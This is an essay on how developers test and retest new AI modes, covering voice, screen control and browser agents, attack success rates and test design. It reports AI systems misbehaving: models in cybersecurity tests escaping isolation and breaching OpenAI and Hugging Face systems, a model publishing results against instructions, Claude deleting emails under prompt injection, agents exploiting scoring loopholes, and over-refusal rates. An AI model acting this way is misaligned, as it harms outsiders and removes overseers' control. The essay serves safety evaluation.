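According to OpenAI's *Be My Eyes*, Be My Eyes first tested image input with a small group of its own employees, starting in early February. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people then used it from March to early August 2023 to get descriptions of photographs they took on their phones. By September the group had grown to 16,000, who together requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

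At that rate, 200 people would take 80 days to request as many descriptions as the larger group did in one. If one description in 25,000 contained a dangerous mistake, the smaller group would probably have received about two during the whole pilot, while the larger group would receive about one a day. A bigger release reveals rare mistakes sooner because it produces more of them. OpenAI would have had to make mistakes 80 times rarer to keep their daily number constant as the group grew 80-fold.

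Testers found that the model could be confidently wrong. One said it had described an item that wasn't on the menu. They also noticed that it got better at reading text and describing scenes during the pilot. OpenAI reports that mistakes became less frequent and less severe, but gives no rates. These testers couldn't easily catch mistakes because they couldn't compare the description with the picture. The person with the menu presumably found out only by trying to order, and any errors that testers didn't discover would have gone unreported.

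The pilot led Be My Eyes to warn people not to rely on the tool to read prescriptions, check food for allergens or cross the street. The app also lets them switch to a human volunteer. OpenAI's early page about the project had celebrated a user who found their way through a railway system with the tool's help. That success is consistent with the warnings, because a tool can guide one person to the right platform and still be too unreliable to use when crossing a busy road.

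Describing faces was the hardest problem. Testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of themselves, people they met and people in social media posts, information that sighted people get by looking in a mirror or around them. One wrote about the value of hearing descriptions of relatives who had died. But a person in a photograph may not want a model to analyse their face, privacy laws may restrict such analysis, and the descriptions could be biased.

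As a compromise, OpenAI worked on letting the product describe faces without naming anyone. This protects a stranger's name, but a description can still reveal other things they would rather keep private. OpenAI left open whether blind people should get special consideration, perhaps including help with identifying people. The pilot couldn't settle that question, but it clearly showed that refusals disadvantage blind users.

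### Text before voice

OpenAI released GPT-4o's text output first, which let outsiders assess the base model while the company was still holding back voice. It brought in METR and Apollo Research after the text release. METR gave a simple agent 86 long tasks in areas such as software engineering, cybersecurity and computer use, and compared the results with those of people working under different time limits. METR found no significant increase over GPT-4 in the abilities it was looking for.

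If METR had found a dangerous increase, the text model would already have been public. OpenAI could still have delayed the voice mode, but the assessments focused on text and images, so they provided little evidence about the risks of speech. Releasing modes one at a time gives outside testers a chance to examine each one, but the developer still has to arrange tests of the new mode before releasing it.

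The limits on the voice alpha had a similar drawback. OpenAI told the model not to sing at all and added filters to block music, mainly to avoid reproducing copyrighted songs. This let people try the voice before OpenAI had worked out how to handle singing, but OpenAI couldn't learn from their conversations how well a less strict rule would work.

Outside testing has been useful for later products too. CyberScoop reports that CAISI's work with OpenAI, which covered ChatGPT agent, revealed two new weaknesses. NIST (2025), the agency that houses CAISI, says CAISI's research led both OpenAI and Anthropic to make concrete security improvements.

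### Emotional reliance on a voice

During early testing of GPT-4o, some people began talking to the model as if they had a bond with it. One said, "This is our last day together." OpenAI thought these cases looked benign but wanted longer studies with more varied groups of people. It suggested that lonely people might benefit from talking to a model, while others might neglect healthy relationships. It also wondered whether people would pick up bad habits from a voice that lets them interrupt whenever they like.

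Red teaming lasted less than four months, so it could hardly have answered this question. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and researchers at MIT began two larger studies. OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment before, according to a New York Times article that the MIT Media Lab excerpts on its website.

In the first study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automatic classifiers on more than 3 million real conversations, without anyone reading them. The classifiers looked for signs such as a user seeking emotional support or the model using a pet name. The researchers also surveyed 4,076 users and followed about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode over three months.

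Even among these heavy users, most showed a typical sign in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Only the top tenth showed the signs regularly, a few of them in more than half of their conversations. Over time, most people's rates stayed level or fell, but a small group's rose. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model or something else in those people's lives had caused the increase.

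In a separate sample of about 400,000 conversations, most of the signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text. People choose which mode to use, and someone who wants to talk about their feelings may prefer to speak, so the difference doesn't show that voices make people attached.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed the second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, to separate these explanations. They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They also assigned some people personal topics and others practical ones, and let the rest talk about anything, which made nine groups of about 109. The trial produced more than 300,000 messages.

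When people were randomly assigned to voice or text, emotional signs in the model's messages were more common in text than in either voice, unlike in ordinary use. Much of the gap between voice and text in ordinary use therefore probably came from who chose voice mode and what they wanted from it.

The effect of voice on people's wellbeing is less clear. In March 2025, Phang and colleagues reported that, for a given amount of use, people assigned to a voice were less lonely, less emotionally dependent and less prone to problematic use than people assigned to text. However, long use of the neutral voice was associated with less contact with other people and more problematic use. The New York Times article summarises the result more simply, reporting that voice made no difference and that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes on average.

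There is good reason to distrust the apparent benefit of voice, because the researchers assigned each participant a mode but let participants choose how long to talk. If a pleasant voice kept lonely people talking longer, voice and text users with the same total time would be different kinds of people. Comparing everyone assigned to each mode avoids this problem.

The finding of no difference between modes also has limits. With about 327 people per mode, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.22 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. It could easily miss a smaller difference, or a large effect on a few people. On average, participants ended the month less lonely but also socialising less. Since all of them used ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether it caused these changes.

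The heaviest users became more dependent and socialised less, but they may have used ChatGPT more because they were already struggling. Design may matter too. Of the tenth of participants who used it most, more came from the group with the engaging voice and no set topic than from any other group. The researchers assigned that voice at random, so it might have encouraged longer conversations, but this tenth was only about 98 people across nine groups, too few to be sure.

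### From a remark to a standard test

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how common attachment was. eMarketer's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* reports that 0.15% of users had conversations indicating heightened emotional attachment. With 400 million weekly users, the number Phang and colleagues gave for early 2025, that would be about 600,000 people. Here is what the same rate would mean for groups the size of those in the early releases and the trial:

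| People in the group | Expected number showing signs | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 981 | 1.5 | 23% |
| 16,000 | 24 | Almost zero |

These figures assume that the pilot group resembles the whole population of users and that the developer recognises every case. Volunteers who spend more time with the mode might show more signs of a problem. Still, a small pilot can easily end without a clear case of a problem that would affect hundreds of thousands of people after a full release.

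By then, OpenAI was changing how the model responded. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts, which led to 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. heise online's *ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI would also cover emotional dependence in its safety tests for future models. This commitment came about 14 months after the warning in the GPT-4o system card. OpenAI's work on emotional reliance in GPT-Live followed in 2026.

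The 65 to 80% reduction in poor responses is encouraging, but OpenAI judged the model's responses by its own standards, and the result doesn't show that people became less dependent. City AM's *ChatGPT* argues that vulnerable people remain at risk because hundreds of millions of people use the product each week. If the number of conversations stays the same, 20 to 35% of the poor responses remain, and their total could return to its old level if usage grows enough.

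Long conversations need separate attention. In 2025, OpenAI listed them among the areas where its safeguards needed strengthening, and it later described new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. It has also worked on summaries that help the model detect risks whose signs are spread across messages. OpenAI has so far focused this work on self-harm and harm to others, so a person's gradually increasing reliance on the model would still need its own test.

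### Harm that only a pattern reveals

When a model can control a screen, a series of ordinary actions can amount to fraud. A user who asks Claude to click a button might be testing a website or running a click farm, which makes money by faking interest in adverts. A filter that checks one request at a time can't distinguish between the two.

In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe how Anthropic dealt with this after the October 2024 launch. Claude first summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words), covering what the user wanted and what happened. It then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one user, and writes a report that describes the overall pattern, rates any harm and cites specific interactions. If a reviewer thinks the report suggests misuse, they read the cited interactions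 and a random sample of the others before Anthropic warns or bans anyone.

The system can flag activity that its instructions don't list. Anthropic's instructions for monitoring computer use did not list explosives, but the system flagged attempts to buy explosive ingredients and components.

Staff compared summaries with the original records and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to assess harm. At that accuracy rate, a user with 300 interactions would still have about 12 summaries that aren't accurate enough. This hardly matters with a click farm, where the other 288 show the same pattern, but one bad summary could hide a single dangerous purchase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also summarised its own activity, so if it didn't detect the harm in a task while doing it, it might miss the harm again in the summary.

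By February 2025, the worst misuse that Sumers and colleagues had seen, apart from the activity of known red teamers, was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. This is mildly reassuring, though the model may have been too clumsy to be useful to criminals. People mostly read the reports that the system flagged, so it is hard to know how much misuse the system missed.

Reading a random sample of unflagged activity would give a better estimate, but Sumers and colleagues warn that it raises privacy concerns. In a research preview, a developer can address these by asking participants to agree to such checks when they join. The developer would also need to look for connections between accounts. A fraudster who spreads 10,000 clicks over 500 accounts makes only 20 from each, and a report on any one account could look innocent. Anthropic has a second system, Clio, that looks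 for patterns across many users.

### Who pays for the lessons

One objection to learning this way is that other people suffer from the mistakes the developer learns from. Shoppers who saw the spam on those marketplaces had not joined a beta. Failures can also hurt users much more badly than a wrong grocery order does. OpenAI reports that a court has combined a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. These are allegations about ChatGPT, so they aren't evidence of what any particular mode did.

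Developers reply in part that users should know the risks and agree to them. Anthropic told companies building on its screen control to isolate Claude from sensitive data, warn their own customers and get those customers' consent before turning the mode on. Phang and colleagues argue that people should opt in to any experiment on emotional wellbeing. An ethics board approved their trial, and each person who completed it received $100. Developers can also argue, as Anthropic did in 2024, that learning from a limited model prevents worse harm later.

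This reply is reasonable for a blind tester who knows that the model invents menu items and still finds it useful, but it is weaker for ordinary customers. The people in the trial gave formal consent before researchers studied how a voice affected them, while other ChatGPT users could try a similar voice without a formal consent process. A warning in the settings may be legally adequate, but few people will understand from it that they could become dependent on the product.

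Users' consent doesn't protect people who never use the mode. A developer can protect them by limiting what the first version may do to others. For example, the model could draft messages and marketplace listings but leave the user to send or publish them. The developer can also pay for losses the model causes and give outsiders a way to report harm. The limits make the release less informative, since the developer won't see how strangers respond to messages the model sends by itself. That seems acceptable at first, because the developer can allow those actions later for a small group.

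### People whom a small group leaves out

The 981 people who finished the trial were 39% of those who joined. People may have dropped out because they found the conversations upsetting or because they found them boring, so it is hard to say which way dropouts biased the results. Most participants aimed for little more than the required five minutes a day. Nearly 70% had never used ChatGPT's voice mode, and 28 days may be too short for them to get used to it, let alone come to rely on it.

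The survey of existing users had different gaps. OpenAI showed it only on the ChatGPT website, although the voice mode had at first been available only on phones. People could also ignore the survey. The classifiers covered only conversations in English. A general assistant may also attract different people from a companion product such as Replika. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* notes that people have reported forming friendships with such chatbots.

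A developer could recruit more of the people it is worried about, such as those who are already lonely. Phang and colleagues found that participants who were lonelier at the start of the trial showed more signs of emotion in their conversations. But exposing vulnerable people to a possible harm is hard to justify, particularly to find out how bad it gets. A safer design would offer them support from the start, check on them often and withdraw them at the first sign of trouble. It would reveal early warning signs, though probably not the full harm.

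Attackers are missing from small releases because attacking so few users doesn't pay. Suppose that preparing an attack costs a criminal £5,000, that one user in 100 encounters it, and that it works on 1% of those who do, earning £500 each time. It would earn about £50 among 1,000 users and about £500,000 among 10 million. The criminal would lose money by attacking the first release and profit by attacking the second, even if the safeguards were identical. Anthropic's Chrome pilot started with 1,000 subscribers, so a first month without attacks would be very weak evidence about what happens when the extension is available to everyone.

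## Revising the test plan as models improve

In October 2024, Anthropic reported that Claude scored 14.9% on OSWorld's computer tasks, where people generally score 70 to 75%. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% and the best agent system 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results. Developers who wrote test plans for the earlier model were planning for a system that failed most of these tasks.

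The scores come from different versions of the test. The site gentic.news, which tracks AI systems, reports that OSWorld-Verified, a July 2025 rebuild of the test, fixed more than 300 faults in the tasks. Fixing a broken task can raise a score without any improvement in the model. But even if faults had made half of the original tasks impossible, Claude's 14.9% score would have been only about 30% on the rest, so most of the rise is probably real. The human score also predates the rebuild, so it is hard to say exactly when models overtook people.

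### Longer tasks

OSWorld-Verified no longer separates the best models well. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on it, and Fable 5's score differs by about nine of the 369 tasks, which could easily be chance. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) therefore introduces 108 harder tasks, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for the originals. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It has to find the right amount among untidy receipts, react to an email that arrives partway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency.

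Opus 4.8 completed only 20.6% of the new tasks but earned 54.8% with partial credit. If the completed tasks received full marks, the others averaged about 43%. In a later run listed by Steel.dev, a site that collects such results, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 27.3% of the tasks and earned 62.7% with partial credit. Someone who compared Sol's 62.7% with Opus 4.8's 20.6% would wrongly conclude that ability had tripled.

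Tests of phone agents have also become harder. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes AndroidWorld as saturated for specialised agents on simple single-app tasks. AndroidWorld's successor, MobileWorld, has tasks that average 27.8 steps and often involve several apps.

Longer tasks give a model more chances to do harm. Suppose it makes a harmful mistake on one step in 1,000. The original OSWorld tasks take about 30 steps, so about 3% of them would include such a mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 used an average of 318 steps on the new tasks, so at the same rate about 27% of them would include one. As people give a better model longer tasks, the risk per task can rise even though the model is no worse at any single step.

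The mistakes also change as models improve. In *OSWorld 2.0*, the agents forgot limits the user had set, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped the final check. They seldom failed because they couldn't click or type. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own errors. OpenAI's original study of Operator's mistakes used 100 everyday tasks and could have missed many of these failures. A developer updating that study should include tasks that last an hour or more and change while the agent is working.

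A more capable agent may also find ways to score well without doing the job. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a request for the shortest walking route, where a scoring program that checked only the places along the way would also accept a driving route. The paper describes looking for such loopholes by reviewing tasks, having coding agents attack the scoring, and reading records of agents' attempts. It also describes looking for correct answers that the scoring would reject. Both checks need repeating when a stronger model arrives, because it may find solutions that earlier models never tried.

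### One product, several attack success rates

Safety scores are even harder to follow over time, as Anthropic's results for Claude in Chrome illustrate:

| Test | Model and safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, 123 cases | Pilot version, no safeguards | 23.6% |
| August 2025, 123 cases | Pilot version, new safeguards | 11.2% |
| November 2025, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 alone | 8.0% |
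| November 2025, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5, improved safeguards | 1.4% |
| August 2026, stronger attacks | Opus 4.5 alone | 17.6% |
| August 2026, stronger attacks | Opus 4.5, November 2025 safeguards | 16.7% |
| August 2026, stronger attacks | Opus 5 alone | 3.8% |
| August 2026, stronger attacks | Opus 5, current safeguards | 0% |
| August 2026, stronger attacks | Fable 5, current safeguards | 0.3% |

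The 123 cases in the first test covered 29 scenarios. In one successful attack, Claude deleted a user's emails without asking. Anthropic said that even an 11.2% attack success rate was an improvement on its existing screen control, which developers had been using since October 2024.

Anthropic also separately tested four browser-specific attack types, and the new safeguards cut their success rate from 35.7% to 0%. It didn't say how many attempts this involved, but the smallest number that gives 35.7% is 14. Zero successes in 14 attempts would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 19%.

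In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) praised Anthropic's openness about the risks but called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". He found it hard to imagine how releasing such a product could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. He also doubted that ordinary users could make good decisions about the security risks.

Anthropic had measured the 11.2% rate in an autonomous mode that it didn't recommend. By default, Claude asked before taking high-risk actions, so the rate for a careful user would probably have been lower. But this defence relies on users' judgement, which Willison doubted. Anthropic agreed that the rate was too high for a general release and said it wanted to get "much closer to zero" first, without naming a figure. Anthropic and Willison therefore disagreed about whether to expose even 1,000 volunteers to the risk. A pilot is easier to defend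 if the volunteers keep the extension away from sensitive accounts, as Anthropic advised.

In November, Anthropic tested the extension with an automated attacker that could combine known techniques and adjust its approach. The improved safeguards reduced the attacker's success rate to between 1.4% and 2.4% for all four models tested. Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, and Anthropic opened the extension to all Max plan subscribers.

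Anthropic based each result on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so 1.4% means roughly 30 to 45 successes. It didn't report how those successes were spread across the test environments. Anthropic wrote that a rate of about 1% was still a meaningful risk.

### Why Opus 4.5 went from 1.4% to 16.7%

Opus 4.5 only appeared to become twelve times easier to attack between November 2025 and August 2026. The main reason is probably that professional red teamers supplied stronger attacks for the later test.

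Other conditions changed as well. Anthropic ran Opus 4.5 without extended thinking in November but with it in 2026, because it couldn't turn thinking off for Fable 5 and wanted to treat the models alike. The AI model that graded the November results was no longer available, so Anthropic used a different one and had people review the successful attacks. Together they produced fewer false positives, which on its own should have lowered the measured rate, so the grading change doesn't explain the rise.

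All these changes prevent a direct comparison between the tests. Comparisons within a test are more reliable, and they suggest that safeguards age quickly:

| Safeguards | Share of successful attacks prevented in the test at the time | Share prevented in the next test |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 53% | 22%, on Sonnet 4 |
| November 2025 | 83%, on Opus 4.5 | 5%, on Opus 4.5 |

In the November test, the extension's original safeguards reduced the attack success rate for Sonnet 4 from 13.8% to 10.7%, which is the 22% reduction. The 5% reduction is the drop from 17.6% to 16.7% in 2026. Both figures are rough, and Anthropic may have used a different model in the pilot. Still, both sets of safeguards did much worse against attacks that Anthropic assembled after building them. The current safeguards' near-perfect results come from a test of the same date as the safeguards, so they could easily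 do worse against the next set of attacks.

Opus 5's improvement is more encouraging because it doesn't depend on a separate filter. On the same attacks, without additional safeguards, it failed 3.8% of the time, compared with 17.6% for Opus 4.5. But Anthropic adds successful attacks to a library and trains later models on it. Opus 5 may have learned from attacks similar to those in the test, while Opus 4.5 came too early to do so. Testing on attacks kept out of the library would show how much of the improvement extends to unfamiliar ones.

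The zeros are limited evidence too. A rate of 0.3% requires at least 286 attempts. If Opus 5 faced about that many, zero successes would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%, so Opus 5 may be no safer than Fable 5. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* gives a different rate, less than 0.08%, from internal tests that combine attack techniques known to work, and warns that the risk is not zero. Readers can't compare the 0.08%, 0.3% and 3.8% in Anthropic's recent documents without checking which model, safeguards and attacks each figure covers.

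### Retiring a test

Anthropic stopped using the attack test it had developed for the Chrome pilot because none of its attacks still worked against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The attacks failed even without the probes that scan web content for hostile instructions and the classifiers that check Claude's actions.

A saturated test can still show that something has broken. For example, a developer might give the extension a new way to read pages and accidentally make an old attack work again. Rerunning the old attacks takes little effort, so a developer can drop the test from its headline results and keep it as a routine check before each release.

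When replacing a test, the developer should run at least one older model on the new version. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.5, which scored 17.6%. Without that result, Opus 5's 3.8% would have looked like a regression from the 1.4% published in November.

It also helps to keep recordings of old test runs, so that a new grader can rescore them if the old one is no longer available. Suppose the old grader marked 80 of 1,000 recorded runs as successful attacks, and a better grader marks only 60. The old model's rate was then 6% instead of 8%, and a new model that scores 6% with the better grader hasn't improved on it.

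The people or programs writing the attacks may also need to change. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that human security researchers consistently found more creative attacks than automated systems did. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says that by October 2026 the company had met its goal of building an automated method at least as good as all the participants in its reward programme combined, though Anthropic judged the comparison itself. That method looks for ways around classifiers that block help with weapons. It may not do as well at hiding instructions on web pages, so a developer should keep using human testers for that kind of attack until the developer has made the same comparison for it.

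### From the user's approval to automatic approval

The 2026 version of Claude in Chrome also changed who approves actions. In the pilot, Claude normally asked the user before it published, bought or shared anything sensitive. Now a classifier can check each action against the user's request and let Claude continue if the action seems safe. According to Anthropic's safety guide, classifier approval is the default in the extension's side panel when it runs through Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work. Users can switch back to approving actions themselves, and Claude still asks before some actions, such as downloading a file.

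This partly answers Willison's doubt about users, since a classifier's checks don't become less thorough after 50 correct grocery orders. If users catch half of an agent's mistakes and a classifier catches 80%, automatic approval is safer. But the developer has to measure both figures, and the attack success rates Anthropic published with the change don't include either.

An ordinary mistake may be harder for the classifier to catch than an attack. Forwarding a user's inbox to a stranger clearly doesn't match a request to draft replies, but buying the wrong size of shoe matches a request to buy shoes quite well. Testers could plant such mistakes and compare how many the classifier catches with how many a group of volunteers catches.

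They should also include dangers that appear several screens before the final click. According to Anthropic's guide, the automatic check can see the latest screenshot. If the check relies mainly on that image, it could approve a hot tub booking for a pregnant client because the page that mentions the pregnancy is no longer on the screen.

Anthropic also blocked financial sites in the pilot, but Claude can now open them with the user's permission. The guide still advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts, and it holds users responsible for everything Claude does in their browser. If Claude buys something without asking, the user may not find out until the parcel arrives. Tests of automatic approval should therefore measure how quickly people notice a mistake and whether they can still undo it.

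### A new base model under the same mode

A developer can also keep the mode and replace the model underneath. When OpenAI moved Operator from GPT-4o to o3 in May 2025, it reran many of the original tests:

| Test | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for confirmation when it should | 92% | 94% |
| Refuses illicit tasks | 97% | 100% |
| Refuses prohibited financial tasks | 97% | 100% |
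| Refuses acceptable tasks (over-refusal) | 30% | 13% |
| Responds safely to a standard set of jailbreaks | 37% | 97% |
| Responds safely to requests for restricted personal data | Could not be run | 100% |

The over-refusal figures fill a gap in the original system card, which measured over-refusal only in conversation. The new model refused more of the harmful tasks and fewer of the acceptable ones, so it was better at telling them apart. A model that was only more cautious would have refused more of both.

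The improvement on jailbreaks seems to have come from the base model, since o3 without screen control also scored 97%. The change in confirmations was small enough to be chance if OpenAI used the same 607 tasks. But Operator now asked for confirmation in every financial transaction in the test, and mistakes in those are likely to be expensive.

OpenAI created the test for restricted personal data after Operator's launch. By then it had changed its testing software to suit newer models and could no longer run the test on the old version. The new model's score of 100% is good, but it doesn't show whether the model improved on the old one. To avoid this, a developer can keep the old system working for a few months after replacing it and run new tests on both.

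OpenAI reran the confirmation test and reviewed nine scenarios in which private data might leak, finding little remaining risk, but it didn't report a new count of mistakes on ordinary tasks. The error study was worth repeating because a stronger model could have made new kinds of mistakes, even if it made fewer of the old ones. Opus 4.6, for example, made a new kind of mistake when it invented a missing email.

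The new results also didn't apply to everyone who used the mode, because OpenAI kept GPT-4o in the version for developers. Businesses building on that version still had a model that gave unsafe answers to 63% of the jailbreaks in the test. A company that offers the same mode with two base models needs to publish and monitor results for both.

### A new mode on a stronger model

OpenAI released Operator when its models were still well below the threshold for severe biological risk. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that "our models' own limitations" had until then made it confident that they were safe to release, as far as the risks it tracked were concerned. Three months later, it launched ChatGPT agent, which it treated as having High capability in biology.

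The developer's task is harder when the model is already dangerous. With Operator, OpenAI mainly had to check whether the mode gave a fairly harmless model a dangerous ability. With ChatGPT agent, it also had to make sure that its protections against weapons research worked when the model was reading websites and running code, because a flaw in the new mode could expose the abilities of a much more dangerous model. Anthropic hoped to avoid this situation when it introduced screen control at Level 2.

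Outside testers at CAISI found two weaknesses in ChatGPT agent even after its launch. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), these could, under certain conditions, have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using for that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

CAISI first thought that attackers couldn't use the weaknesses because of other protections. It then combined them with a prompt injection, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A security team examining only the software might have dismissed the weaknesses, and one testing only the model's response to hostile text might never have found them. Developers need some testers who can attack the whole product, especially when a new mode connects several tools.

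This example only partly supports adding modes before the model is dangerous. OpenAI had six months of experience with Operator when it launched ChatGPT agent, but CAISI still found new weaknesses. Experience with a limited model can provide a starting point for testing, but a stronger model with more tools needs its own tests.

### What triggers a new round of tests

Developers' rules for severe risks set out some of the occasions for retesting. OpenAI's April 2025 framework applies to any new or updated release that could plausibly reach a danger threshold, unless an existing safeguards report already addresses the risks. It lists new frontier models, substantially more capable agents, small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains, and "significant new features" that make earlier assessments no longer reasonably apply.

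A new interaction mode seems to fit that last description. But under the framework, a further-trained version of a model below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to think its capability has risen significantly. OpenAI made Operator by further training GPT-4o, so a similar mode could fall under either rule. In unclear cases, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides.

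The framework also covers cases where a model becomes more dangerous without any update. OpenAI says it will reassess its tests when elicitation techniques improve. For screen control, this could mean retesting an old model when someone publishes a better program for connecting it to a browser.

The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI began rewriting its safety framework in August 2026, after concluding that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

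Anthropic relies more on periodic reviews. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July sets out the scope and timing of Risk Reports and provides for outside review. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also covers unreleased models and describes a review before staff start using a model internally.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an independent assessment of an earlier version of the policy, finds the reports valuable for transparency but still largely reliant on what the company says about itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi describes flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle. Flexibility is useful when a new mode creates a risk that no rule covers, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the company should have tested again.

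Periodic reviews can catch gradual changes that no single release would reveal. But a mode released a week after one review might not be assessed until the next, so developers also need a list of changes that require testing straight away.

Rules of either kind miss most of the problems with a new mode if they apply only to catastrophes. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A browser agent could regularly email the wrong people without causing harm close to that scale. The developer therefore needs its own triggers for ordinary harm, such as a new permission, a change in who approves actions, or a tenfold increase in users.

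### When the test itself does harm

Most methods for testing limited models assume that a test failure hurts nobody outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards in internal cybersecurity tests got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models compromised parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during tests.

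Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who compared the incident to an aircraft on a test flight falling on people who weren't even passengers. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the test, and limiting the models' public release would not have protected it.

These models were taking hacking tests, so the incidents don't show that ordinary screen-control tests are equally dangerous. But an agent with a live browser already has a way to reach outsiders. During Operator's testing, OpenAI could reasonably rely on staff to step in before the model did real harm. Human intervention works much less well when the agent is faster and more capable, or when thousands of tests run at once.

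Suppose a developer runs a test 10,000 times. If the model reaches a real system by mistake in one run in a million, the chance that this happens at least once is about 1%. If a stronger model does so in one run in 10,000, the chance is about 63%. A test plan that is cautious for the first model would therefore be reckless for the stronger one.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the growing risks of developing and testing models internally to the models' growing capabilities, and Axios reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks that summer. This link strengthens the case for testing a mode while the model is limited, because the tests are safer then, but it doesn't support an early public release in the same way.

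OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent in a supposedly offline environment reached an outside chatbot. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that training restarted on 1 October without live internet access. Agents can still use browsers and screen control, but on a stored copy of web material that OpenAI calls an "offline world". The company says this is enough for training and most tests.

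The isolation needs testing too. After the July incident, OpenAI kept a few connections for purposes like logging and authentication, and had AI agents look for ways through them. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost every one of these services, each giving them some limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes continuing these attacks with the company's strongest models. This is sensible because a newer model may be able to escape an environment that contained an earlier one.

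Offline copies are less realistic than live websites, but *OSWorld 2.0* shows that developers can recover some of that realism. It runs 31 websites of its own, including a bank and an email service, sends new messages while the agent is working, and provides a simulated user who can answer questions.

Developers can look for some of the remaining problems by having staff use the mode before its public release, but these trials can no longer be assumed harmless. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work on a task for a long time. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole tasks before letting staff use the model again. Transformer reports that during this period the model posted test results publicly, despite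 instructions to keep them private. Staff trials of a powerful agent therefore need monitoring and a quick way to stop the agent.

### Matching the tests to the change

A developer doesn't have to repeat every test after every update. This plan starts from what has changed:

| What changed | Repeat | Replace | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model | Refusals, over-refusal, confirmations and prompt injection | Attacks chosen because they beat the old model | A new study of ordinary mistakes, including impossible tasks |
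| The agent's tools or permissions | Prompt injection and ordinary mistakes | Risk ratings that assumed the agent lacked the tool | Attacks that combine the new tool with existing ones |
| A classifier approves actions instead of the user | Confirmations for actions that still need the user | Measurements of how many mistakes users catch, with the same measurement for the classifier | Dangers shown only on earlier screens, and harmless actions that the classifier blocks |
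| Models score near the top of an ability test | A small sample, to catch new faults | Short tasks, with jobs lasting an hour or more | Changes during the task, and checks for loopholes in the scoring |
| No attack in the test succeeds | The old attacks, as a routine check | The headline score, with one from attacks written for the current model | Attacks that the developer keeps out of training |
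| The grader or testing software | Scoring of saved recordings | Comparisons with scores from the old set-up | An older model, run under the new conditions |
| The base model reaches a severe-risk threshold | Tests of the weapons safeguards in every mode | Ratings that relied on the model's limitations | Outside attacks on the whole product |
| The number or type of users | Checks for rare mistakes and misuse | Estimates based only on the pilot group | Longer studies of slow harms, such as emotional reliance |
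| The model might escape the test environment | Attacks on the isolation before each round of tests | Live websites, with offline copies | Monitoring of every test run, and a way to stop it |
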